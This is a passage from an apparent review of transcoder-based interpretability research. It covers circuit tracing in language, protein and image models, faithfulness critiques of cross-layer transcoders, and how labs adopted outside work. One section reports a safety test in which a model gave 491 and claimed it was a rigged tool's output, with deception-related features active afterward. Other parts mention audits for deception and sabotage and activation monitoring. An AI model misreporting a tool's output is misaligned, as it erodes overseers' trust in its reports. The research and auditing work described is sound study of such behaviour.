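Zhao and colleagues compared their classifier with ten other methods. Five used only the model's output probabilities, and five used its internal activations. Two of the second group were probes, small classifiers trained on the average activations over a step. The table shows the best of the ten on each measure. AUROC is the probability, as a percentage, that a method gives a random wrong step a higher error score than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50. The false alarm rate is the share of correct steps flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong ones.

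| | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| AUROC, graphs | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| False alarm rate, best baseline | 88.42% | 63.33% | 86.34% |
| False alarm rate, graphs | 79.17% | 37.09% | 79.61% |

The graphs did best in every comparison, most clearly on arithmetic, but they are still far from a usable checker. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong, and a threshold that caught 114 of them would also flag nearly 3,700 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computing to be a practical verifier, and they present it as a scientific instrument.

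The results are less clear about whether the graphs themselves help. When Zhao and colleagues removed one group of statistics at a time, the measures of graph shape, such as density and path length, mattered least. The arithmetic score fell from 92.47 to 90.89 without them, and to 88.31 without the statistics on node influence and activation. None of the ten baselines used transcoder activations without a graph, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the transcoders alone. The probes may also have been a weak comparison. On two of the three problem sets, the simple probes' best layer, out of 32, was the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything.

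Zhao and colleagues also computed the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being judged. The arithmetic score was 85.95, still well above every baseline, so the graph contains some warning of a mistake before the model makes it.

The signs of a mistake differ between kinds of problem. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, and one trained on logic scored 44.37, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three sets together mostly solved this, with scores of 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K, though the score on logic fell to 65.18. The classifier seems to have learned what mistakes look like in each kind of problem, so it would need labelled examples of any new kind.

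Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct individual mistakes. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue from the point of the mistake, it added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. In a second example, they fixed an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that a graph can lead researchers to a feature that affects the answer, but not how often this works, and Zhao and colleagues don't offer it as a general solution.

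They had avoided reasoning models, which are trained to search and change course, because their long, winding answers make single steps harder to study. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses circuit-tracer to examine such a model. Its transcoder adapters learn features for what changed in the MLP layers when further training turned a base model into a reasoning model. In the case study, the model is solving a maths problem when it writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The largest contributions to "Wait" came from adapter features that promote words for backtracking, which links the habit to the further training. Graphs for other occurrences looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model. But a feature that promotes "Wait" explains only the last step, and a developer would also want to know what activated it.

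### Images, cells and proteins

Other researchers have taken the method beyond language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images and text. The study trains its own per-layer transcoders and relies on human experts to turn each graph into a circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders to FLUX.1 [schnell]. This model generates images by removing noise in stages, so the transcoders also take the current stage as an input. Like the original method, DifFRACT freezes attention for each prompt.

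*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses the 2024 attribution formula on models trained on data from individual cells. It recommends transcoders because they extract "input-invariant features". The 2024 paper claimed only that the connections between features are the same for every input, while the activations still depend on the cell or sentence.

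The most detailed results concern proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids much as text models predict words. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026), Tsui, Talreja and colleagues used 5 million protein sequences to train a CLT for the smallest ESM2 model, which has six layers and 8 million parameters. They call their system ProtoMech.

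They tested ProtoMech on two tasks, deciding whether a protein belongs to a given family and predicting how well mutated versions of a protein function. The second task used 12 sets of laboratory measurements. For each task, they trained a small classifier or predictor on the output of ESM2's last MLP layer, then gave it ProtoMech's reconstruction of that output instead.

| | Protein family (F1 score) | Function of mutants (rank correlation) |
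|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| ProtoMech, all features | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Per-layer transcoders, all features | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| ProtoMech, circuit only | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Per-layer transcoders, circuit only | 0.49 | 0.35 |

ProtoMech thus kept 89% of ESM2's score on the first task and 82% on the second. These percentages measure task performance and don't show how much of ESM2's internal computation ProtoMech reproduces. Tsui and colleagues kept the attention layers' outputs at their original values throughout. When they let errors pass through attention, performance dropped substantially.

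The cross-layer design made a large difference on protein families but a small one on mutants, where scores varied far more between datasets than between methods. Its advantage on families is larger than any difference in the August 2025 GPT-2 comparison. Both kinds of transcoder had the same number of active features and the same settings, but the cross-layer transcoder has more weights, which may explain part of its lead.

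The circuits in the table contain about 150 to 170 features, less than 1% of the total. Tsui and colleagues added features in order of attribution until a circuit reached 70% of ESM2's score or matched the full replacement model. The share of performance that the circuits kept, 79% and 74%, therefore partly reflects this stopping rule, and the small number of features they needed is more informative. Some of the features match known biology. For example, one in layer 3 detects the short sequence histidine, arginine, aspartate, which protein kinases need to work.

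The researchers also strengthened features in the circuits to design new variants of seven proteins, each with at most five mutations. Another neural network, trained on the laboratory data, scored the designs, and ProtoMech beat per-layer transcoders in 71% of comparisons. The designs themselves still need laboratory testing.

*Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends the approach to ProGen3, a model that generates proteins. There too, CLTs did substantially better than per-layer transcoders at reproducing the model's predictions and its scores for how well a protein functions.

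## 2025 to 2026: do cross-layer transcoders show the model's real computation?

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues themselves raised the concern that the shorter graphs of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may no longer describe the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph for 18L contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which the CLT graph replaces with features in layer 1.

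They saw two benefits in this. The reader doesn't have to merge the seven features by hand, and one missing feature in the middle can't break the path back to the input. But in the per-layer graph, some of the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced one another from layer to layer. The CLT graph lacked this structure, so it is unfaithful to 18L if the model really works this way.

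Merging the seven layers loses nothing if they only amplify one signal, but it deletes a step if one layer computes something that a later layer needs. Ameisen and colleagues warned that even a CLT with no error on its training text might use different mechanisms from the model's and go wrong on unusual text. They hoped to limit this by training on varied text and making the CLT match every layer's output, and otherwise relied on interventions to check the result.

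### A transcoder that memorises

In August 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gave a concrete case of how a transcoder can misrepresent a model's computation. Chris Olah, who had signed Anthropic's January 2024 note on transcoders, wrote that he had underestimated how much changed when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a model represents, so a poor one is at worst hard to use, whereas a transcoder describes a computation. It can have readable features and a low error and still reach its answers by different steps from the model's, much as two sorting algorithms can return the same list.

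His toy layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which needs two ReLU neurons per number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs found these neurons. Olah then repeated one input in the training data, a list with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. At a repetition rate of 5%, the transcoder learned an additional feature that fired on this input and produced all three 1s at once.

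Suppose such a feature adds the first three numbers and subtracts 2. On the repeated input its activation is 1, and it writes 1 in each of the three places. One active feature has replaced three, so the sparsity penalty is lower. If the first number then rises to 1.1, only the first output of the real layer rises, but the feature's activation rises to 1.1 and raises all three of the transcoder's outputs. The transcoder has memorised an input that the layer treats like any other. Whether such features formed depended on how often the input was repeated multiplied by how strongly training favoured sparsity.

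Olah proposed penalising this during training by comparing Jacobians, the tables that record how each output responds to a small change in each input. In the example, the real layer's table has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, while the memorising feature fills a three-by-three block. Comparing full tables takes a lot of computation, but training can instead multiply both by the same random vector and compare the results, which gives the right penalty on average. This removed the memorising feature, though some of the other features were slightly rotated.

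Olah did not think a perfect match was desirable in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer will respond slightly along directions unrelated to the current input, and a good transcoder should ignore those directions. He asked readers to treat the note as preliminary.

His example uses an ordinary single-layer transcoder, so per-layer transcoders (PLTs) can have this problem too. But he thought the problem was limited there, because each transcoder has to map the real input of one layer to its real output through a single nonlinearity. A CLT is less constrained, because a feature in layer 1 can help produce the output of layer 3 without reading anything that layer 2 computed.

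### Two steps become one

Georg Lange and three co-authors showed what this can lead to in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), which began as a one-week research sprint. They set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its true circuit. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1, and computes whether both $a \neq b$ and $c \neq d$.

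It does this in two MLP layers without attention. The first, layer 0, has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The sum of all four neurons is therefore the number of pairs that differ, and layer 1 needs only one neuron to check whether that number is 2:

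$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so nothing overlaps.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but only eight features were active, all of them in layer 0. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and write the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detect that a pair is equal and cancel the corresponding values. The real circuit runs from the inputs to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and from there to $i$. The CLT instead has separate paths from the inputs to the intermediate values and to $i$. A PLT trained on the same network has to compute layer 1's output from layer 1's input, and its layer 1 features did read the intermediate values.

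A small example shows why sparse training favours the shortcut. For the input $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=1$, $d=-1$, the values of $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1, and we assume each feature writes exactly these values. The last column uses Anthropic's tanh penalty with the penalty's own constant $c$ set to 4.

| | Active features | Total length of what each writes | Older L1-style penalty | Tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
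| Following the network's steps | 3 | 1, 1 and 1 | 3λ | about 3λ |
| Shortcut | 1 | √3, or about 1.73 | 1.73λ | about λ |

The shortcut is cheaper under both penalties, just as one cross-layer feature is cheaper than a chain of repeated ones.

The trained toy networks don't show this saving directly, because Lange and colleagues tuned both the CLT and the PLT to about two active features per input. The experiment shows that a CLT can take the shortcut with no loss of accuracy, and the count gives a reason to expect it. The toy also makes shortcuts unusually easy, because 16 inputs fit in a small lookup table. A language model sees far more varied inputs, and imitating several layers with one usually takes many more features. Lange and colleagues accept this, and expect a CLT to move a significant part of the computation into early layers, but not all of it.

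One researcher who discussed the study with them said that he cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions. The CLT's circuit for the toy network does lead to one. On the input above, deleting $e$ from the residual stream after layer 0 changes the real network's answer from 1 to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The CLT predicts that the answer will stay at 1, because its layer 0 feature has already written it.

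### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence from these models is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of text. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs were also trained together under one loss, but they had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the CLT's extra features in layer 0 are not there simply because that layer needs more to reconstruct.

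The imbalance looks milder in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B that can divide 360 active features freely among 36 layers. The middle layers got the most, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16. Layer 3 got 13.8, far more than it needed given its low error, and the last layer got 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the surplus in early layers to an effect that Lange and colleagues describe, in which a feature can write to many layers but counts as active only once. Their JumpReLU CLT had a similar distribution and peaked in the same layer.

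Lange and colleagues also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using the open CLT from the Anthropic fellows and Google DeepMind's PLTs. They measured how much of the positive contribution to the most likely next token came from each layer's features. The total grew steadily with depth for the PLTs, but nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT. A faithful CLT would also shift some influence towards early layers, because CLTs are designed to merge repeated features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

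Their most specific case is the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features contribute to this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. In this account, general grammar explains much of the prediction, and memorisation adds a correction. The CLT graph also has a "say sell" feature, but it connects mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify tokens or fire almost everywhere. A reader of that graph would conclude that Gemma simply looks the phrase up.

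When the researchers tested the verb features on other text, the features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing modestly against them changed "sell" to "selling" in the licence and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had made up. This suggests that the CLT left out something Gemma can use. However, the evidence concerns only one phrase, and the CLT may have missed these features, as any transcoder misses some. Lange and colleagues concede that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the PLTs.

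*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin (now an Anthropic fellow) and Mateusz Piotrowski (now at Anthropic), adds indirect evidence. They looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron of the original model. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to that of the real MLP layer. The neuron-like features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other features together gave about 0.05.

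In two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that relied more on writing to later layers tended to be less similar to any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski tentatively suggest that the cross-layer connections are not faithful. Their measure may unfairly penalize CLTs, since a feature that rightly combines the work of several layers need not match a single neuron in any of them. They looked only at responses to tiny changes and did not test interventions on the CLTs.

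### What still favours cross-layer transcoders

None of this shows that PLTs are more faithful overall. Olah's toy transcoder had no cross-layer decoders and was still unfaithful. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed 18L and its replacement models, the CLT and PLT versions matched 18L about equally well. A CLT graph can still be a good source of hypotheses if the researcher then tests the steps it leaves out.

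The usual interventions are weak tests of those steps. If a CLT feature in layer 1 stands for a chain of three real steps, suppressing it will probably change the output, since it is still an early cause. The experiment can therefore succeed even if the middle of the graph is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper mainly about another interpretability method, argues that an explanation drawn from a replacement model applies to the original only if the replacement is faithful. It compares the replacement to a model organism, such as a laboratory mouse, that biologists study to understand another animal.

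*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's rhyming experiment using open CLTs and open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. It reproduced the pattern of effects from steering at the line break, but found no features there for the planned word. It concludes that reproducing the pattern is not the same as finding the circuit. It also warns that when researchers inject a feature for a word and count how often that word appears, the feature may be producing the word directly, without planning. The 70% success rate in the Haiku study of 25 poems was a count of this kind, although other results from that study, such as the changed wording earlier in the line, are harder to explain this way.

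Graph scores are the other argument for CLTs. CLTs scored higher than PLTs in the August 2025 comparison by Lindsey and colleagues, and better training has raised their scores since. On 100 prompts, the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues designed had an average replacement score of 0.617, against 0.589 for their JumpReLU version, with a fifth fewer active features. But these scores don't test whether the path through the features matches the model's own computation. The toy CLT of Lange and colleagues makes no reconstruction errors, so it would get a perfect replacement score even though its circuit is wrong. In real graphs, a shortcut can even raise the score, because shorter paths tend to score higher.

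### Changing the training or the units

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to CLT training that they had not tried. The one they consider most promising in the near term is a penalty that sums the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers, instead of taking the length of the concatenated vectors. In the toy example, this would raise the shortcut's total from √3 to √2 + 1, or about 2.41. A single layer 0 feature for $e$ and $g$ plus a separate layer 1 feature for $i$ would have the same total, so the shortcut would lose its advantage under an L1-style penalty.

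A tanh penalty could undo the fix, since it levels off well before 2.41 and would still penalize the shortcut like a single feature. This may explain why a researcher who tried summed lengths on CLTs for Qwen3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Applying tanh to each layer's length separately would avoid the problem.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to a few nearby layers. With 80 layers and a window of five, a CLT would need about 400 decoder blocks instead of 3,240. This would rule out long shortcuts, and training would take much less compute. Shortcuts within the window would remain, and a feature that really lasts for 30 layers would again appear several times.

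Anthropic also tried a different unit. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace an MLP layer with a set of linear maps, each of which is active only on some tokens:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The vector $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active, and $\phi$ is a nonlinearity such as JumpReLU. The matrix $U_tV_t$ maps the layer's input to a contribution to its output. A transform can write in different directions for different inputs, unlike a transcoder feature, which always writes in one direction. Each mixture, or MOLT, reads and writes at a single layer, so it can't write directly to later layers as a CLT can.

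Addition was part of the motivation. Adding 6 rotates every digit by 216° on the number circle from the helix account, and a rotation is a linear map. One transform that is active when the second number ends in 6 could therefore handle all ten last digits of the first number. Ten transforms would cover the hundred pairs of digits, whereas a transcoder tends to learn separate features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9.

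On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed better at a given sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. This comparison favors MOLTs, because L0 counts an active transform as one unit even though it can read and write up to 512 directions. The faithfulness test, which compares Jacobians with those of the real layer, is less affected by this. On 18L, the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially closer than the transcoders'. The transcoders also seemed to get less faithful as they grew, while the MOLTs stayed more stable. This is partly because a MOLT, unlike a transcoder, can respond to small changes along far more directions than it has active units.

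However, MOLTs are harder to interpret. It is fairly easy to see when a transform is active, such as on full stops or Spanish text, but much harder to say what it does. In the graphs, SAE features are the nodes and transforms label the edges between them, much as attention heads do in Anthropic's work on attention. Some of these edges were clear, but others ran through transforms that activate on words like "is", and one linked a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which adds little to the explanation. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe the results as incomplete and do not claim that MOLTs should replace transcoders.

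When they published, they learned of a similar design, the Mixture of Decoders, which Oldfield and colleagues had proposed in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025). It lets every transform use all the available directions and saves memory by sharing weights between transforms. Oldfield and colleagues report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Other researchers avoid the stand-in by training transformers in which most weights are zero from the start, which makes their circuits easier to read but reduces their capability.

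### A test that could separate the two

An intervention can help show which graph is faithful only if the two graphs predict different results. Lange and colleagues propose breaking the link between layers, as in the example where $e$ disappears after layer 0. On the Copenhagen prompt, researchers could remove the Denmark signal from 18L's residual stream just after it first appears, leaving the earlier Copenhagen signal alone. If the per-layer graph is right, the later Copenhagen and Denmark signals should both weaken. If the CLT graph is right, layer 1 drives the answer directly, and little should change apart from the removed signal.

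The later MLP layers would have to run freely during this experiment, because constrained patching could hide the effect. The direction to remove should also come from a source other than the transcoder being tested, such as a comparison of the model's activations on many prompts about different countries. Even then, a null result would be ambiguous, because the model might recompute the missing signal from other information.

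Only Anthropic can run this test on 18L, but anyone can run a version on the MIT License prompt in Gemma 2 2B. The steering result on that prompt favours the PLT graph, since the CLT graph has no verb features to steer. But steering hard enough along a direction that promotes a verb form might change the output even if Gemma had not been relying on that direction. A stronger experiment would scramble the list of verbs earlier in the prompt, restore only the present-tense signal at the end, and check whether the model goes back to the present tense.

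## 2025 to 2026: what came back to Anthropic and the other laboratories

Most critics of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) could test them only on open models, so their work bears on Claude only if Anthropic takes it up. A laboratory can do that by citing an outside finding and revising its own account, adopting an outside tool or design, hiring the people involved, or changing its research plans. Citations and affiliations are public, but laboratories seldom publish which software their staff use or why a project ended. The evidence that outside work influenced tools or plans is therefore often only that the change came afterward.

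### Citations, and a critique without a reply

Anthropic's papers since May 2025 credit outside researchers several times, mostly for reaching a similar idea independently. The note on sparse mixtures of linear transforms credits the Mixture of Decoders in this way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method and credits a researcher named Chalnev, who had independently arrived at a closely related approach. The team had already built its own version when it learned of his work while preparing the paper.

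An outside finding had more effect on the August 2025 joint report by Lindsey and colleagues. In that report, Ameisen and two co-authors used Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix account of addition as an example of structure that transcoders miss. In October 2025, Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of the geometric structure behind a counting task. The joint report may have encouraged that study, but the only evidence for a link is the timing and the shared subject.

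Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the critique of CLTs by Lange and colleagues, dated 2 February 2026 in LessWrong's *Transformer Circuits* index. Six posts appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread between then and 6 July, and none mentions transcoders in its title or summary.

Anthropic's researchers kept using CLTs, however. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked why features that look alike can have different effects. On the prompt "What is the color of grass?", two active CLT features seemed to represent green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

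To explain the difference, the team listed the later features that each feature connects to, ranked by the co-activation-weighted scores from the March 2025 paper. The feature that had no effect connects to features for colour codes such as "#6dbe5b". The other connects to features for colour names, including one that promotes the word "green". They then asked for the code for green, and inhibiting the feature that previously had no effect changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

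For a broader test, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which one. On their scale, a score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
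|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts, plus its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Goel and her co-authors don't discuss the critique, but their result has some bearing on it. The lists of connections come from the CLT's weights. If those connections were purely an artifact of training, the lists should not help predict what happens in the original model. But the gain is modest, there were only ten groups, and the lists may have helped only by making each feature's subject clearer.

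### Attribution graphs in Claude's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes the model and its safety tests. The alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour such as deception and sabotage, includes attribution graphs among its methods.

In one test, the researchers gave the model a maths problem whose answer was 491 and a tool they had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and claimed this was the tool's output. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive.

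The attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" was active there. When it wrote its answer, it attended to both that earlier result and a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output, and the earlier result had the stronger effect. The deception features became active after the model had written 491. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't inserted the number to deceive, but that it then recognised the discrepancy and internally represented its own answer as misleading.

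So a graph helped answer a safety question about a commercial model before its release. But the case concerns a single transcript, and the card describes no intervention on the two competing features. Suppressing "ends in 91" and checking whether the model then reported 492 would have been a direct test.

The tools were almost certainly Anthropic's own. The card cites the March 2025 paper for the method and says the graphs use weakly causal crosscoders, following the attention work of Kamath and colleagues. The open circuit-tracer library loads transcoders instead and does not explain attention.

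Because it used crosscoders, this audit also kept the attribution graph but dropped the transcoder. Its edges through MLP layers therefore have the same drawback as those in Kamath and colleagues' graphs. This drawback matters little to an auditor who wants to explain a single transcript. The critique by Lange and colleagues can't explain the choice, because Kamath and colleagues had published their method six months earlier.

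Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the same case in their May 2026 paper. They report that the system prompt presented the tool's output as hidden from the user but told the model to report results accurately. In their account, a newer tool that describes activations in words suggested the explanation, and the attribution graph then supported it. The card credits a similar tool, an "activation oracle" to be explained in later work, so the two are probably the same tool. The paper is a second account of the same investigation, so it is not an independent replication. It recommends generally using the newer tool to suggest hypotheses, then checking them with methods that may need more resources.

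Anthropic continued to examine its models' activations in later audits. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on what Anthropic calls white-box analyses, including large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of these methods, the researchers used gradient attributions to find the causally important SAE features in a middle layer. This method uses some of the same mathematics as an attribution graph, but features from one layer can't show how a computation moves from layer to layer.

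### Fellows, hires and joint papers

Outside researchers have come to Anthropic most visibly through its Fellows program. Two of the fellows, Hanna and Piotrowski, wrote circuit-tracer. The November 2025 paper by Hanna and colleagues lists Piotrowski's affiliation as Anthropic and Hanna's as the University of Amsterdam, although both had done the work as fellows. Piotrowski was at Anthropic in October 2026. Hanna continued to maintain the library and studied planning in language models with Ameisen, one of his former mentors.

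Stepan Shabalin, who represented EleutherAI in the August 2025 comparison of transcoders, had also become an Anthropic fellow by the time he and Piotrowski published *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. That paper tentatively questions whether the cross-layer connections of CLTs are faithful. By October 2026, some of Anthropic's staff and fellows therefore had doubts like those of Lange and colleagues, whether or not those doubts changed the company's plans.

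Subhash Kantamneni, who proposed the helix account of addition with Tegmark, is a joint first author of the May 2026 paper, which lists every author as affiliated with Anthropic. His affiliation shows that he joined the company's research, but not that Anthropic accepted his account.

The Fellows program also brings work on open models into Anthropic's publications. The June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* includes a fellows project by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson that addresses a practical problem in auditing. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and researchers have to decide which ones to examine more closely or trace with an attribution graph.

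Their solution is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. In tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out the right turn from a set of ten by its features 74% of the time, compared with 95% using an ordinary SAE's features. But in 77% of comparisons, it judged that the turn-averaged features described the turn more completely.

Ideas also travel through joint writing, although it can be hard to tell in which direction. In the August 2025 report, Nanda and Lindsey suggested judging interpretability tools by auditing games, in which researchers try to discover a trait that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested their tool this way, but they used a model that Marks and colleagues had introduced before the joint report. The report cites the work of Marks and colleagues as a precedent,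 so its suggestion was part of an agenda that Anthropic already shared.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind adopted Anthropic's design early. Its contribution to the August 2025 report describes software the team wrote for its own work on CLTs. In December, the team included CLTs in Gemma Scope 2.

The release also includes transcoders with skip matrices, which researchers at EleutherAI proposed in January 2025 and which Google DeepMind recommends for attribution graphs. This is one of the clearest cases of a large laboratory adding a non-profit's design to its standard tools, but Google DeepMind didn't say in the announcement where the idea came from, so the evidence is the match between the designs.

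In the same announcement, DeepMind's team said it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". It had explained why in March 2025, after testing whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They did worse than linear probes, and the team concluded that improving SAEs was no longer among the best uses of its time.

That decision came two months before the release of circuit-tracer, so outsiders' work with the library can't have caused it. It was also based on tests of SAEs as detectors, which don't show how useful transcoders are for tracing circuits. But Nanda, who leads the team, remained interested in other approaches. In August 2025, he and Lindsey listed several alternatives to attribution graphs for generating hypotheses, including probes, reading a model's written reasoning and observing its behaviour.

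The team seems to have released its CLTs mainly for other people to use, since it said in the announcement that it hoped the collection would be useful to the community. DeepMind thus adopted the design without making it a research priority.

Zhao and colleagues at Meta used the open circuit-tracer library to study reasoning mistakes, and Zhao later helped extend it.

### Later tools on Neuronpedia

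Since circuit-tracer, Anthropic and its fellows have released several more tools through Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia credits them as follows:

| Tool | Credit | Published | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis | Lu and colleagues, Anthropic Fellows | by January 2026 | Monitoring and stabilising a model's character |
| HeadVis | Luger, Kamath and colleagues, Anthropic | May 2026 | Studying what individual attention heads do |
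| Natural Language Autoencoders | Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues, Anthropic | May 2026 | Describing activations in words |
| Jacobian Lens | Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic | July 2026 | Listing words a model is inclined to produce |

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two copies of the language model it describes. The first receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second, which keeps only the model's layers up to the one where the activation came from, reads the description and tries to recreate the vector. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover the vector accurately:

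$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h))\big\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, AV (the activation verbalizer) is the copy that writes, and AR (the activation reconstructor) is the copy that reads. Both first learn from summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. After this stage, the descriptions capture 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

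Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to repeat the rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the descriptions referred to a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time. The result agrees with the earlier finding about Haiku without relying on transcoder features. Because the edited description contained "mouse", the steering may have worked partly by promoting that word directly.

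NLA descriptions also contain made-up details. For the rhyme prompt, they refer to earlier text that doesn't exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur over several tokens and not to trust individual claims.

The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates how an activation at layer $\ell$ affects what the model will write, either immediately or later:

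$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all token positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens represent concepts that the activation tends to make the model express.

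Like the input-invariant connections of the 2024 transcoders, the lens gives a general result, but it averages over many inputs to get it and does not replace the MLP layers. This averaging loses the intermediate steps. The lens also identifies only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

Anthropic released both tools much as it had released circuit tracing. It published training code and trained NLAs for open models, with an interactive page on Neuronpedia. It also published a library for the Jacobian lens, and Neuronpedia used it to prepare lenses for open models. Outsiders can test the methods on those models but can't repeat the experiments on Claude's activations, the same limitation as with the Haiku graphs.

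Neither tool replaces attribution graphs. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from techniques that find its algorithms, and places the Jacobian lens in the first group. The lens can show that a model is representing a concept, but a researcher who wants to know how the model computed that concept still needs a way to trace circuits.
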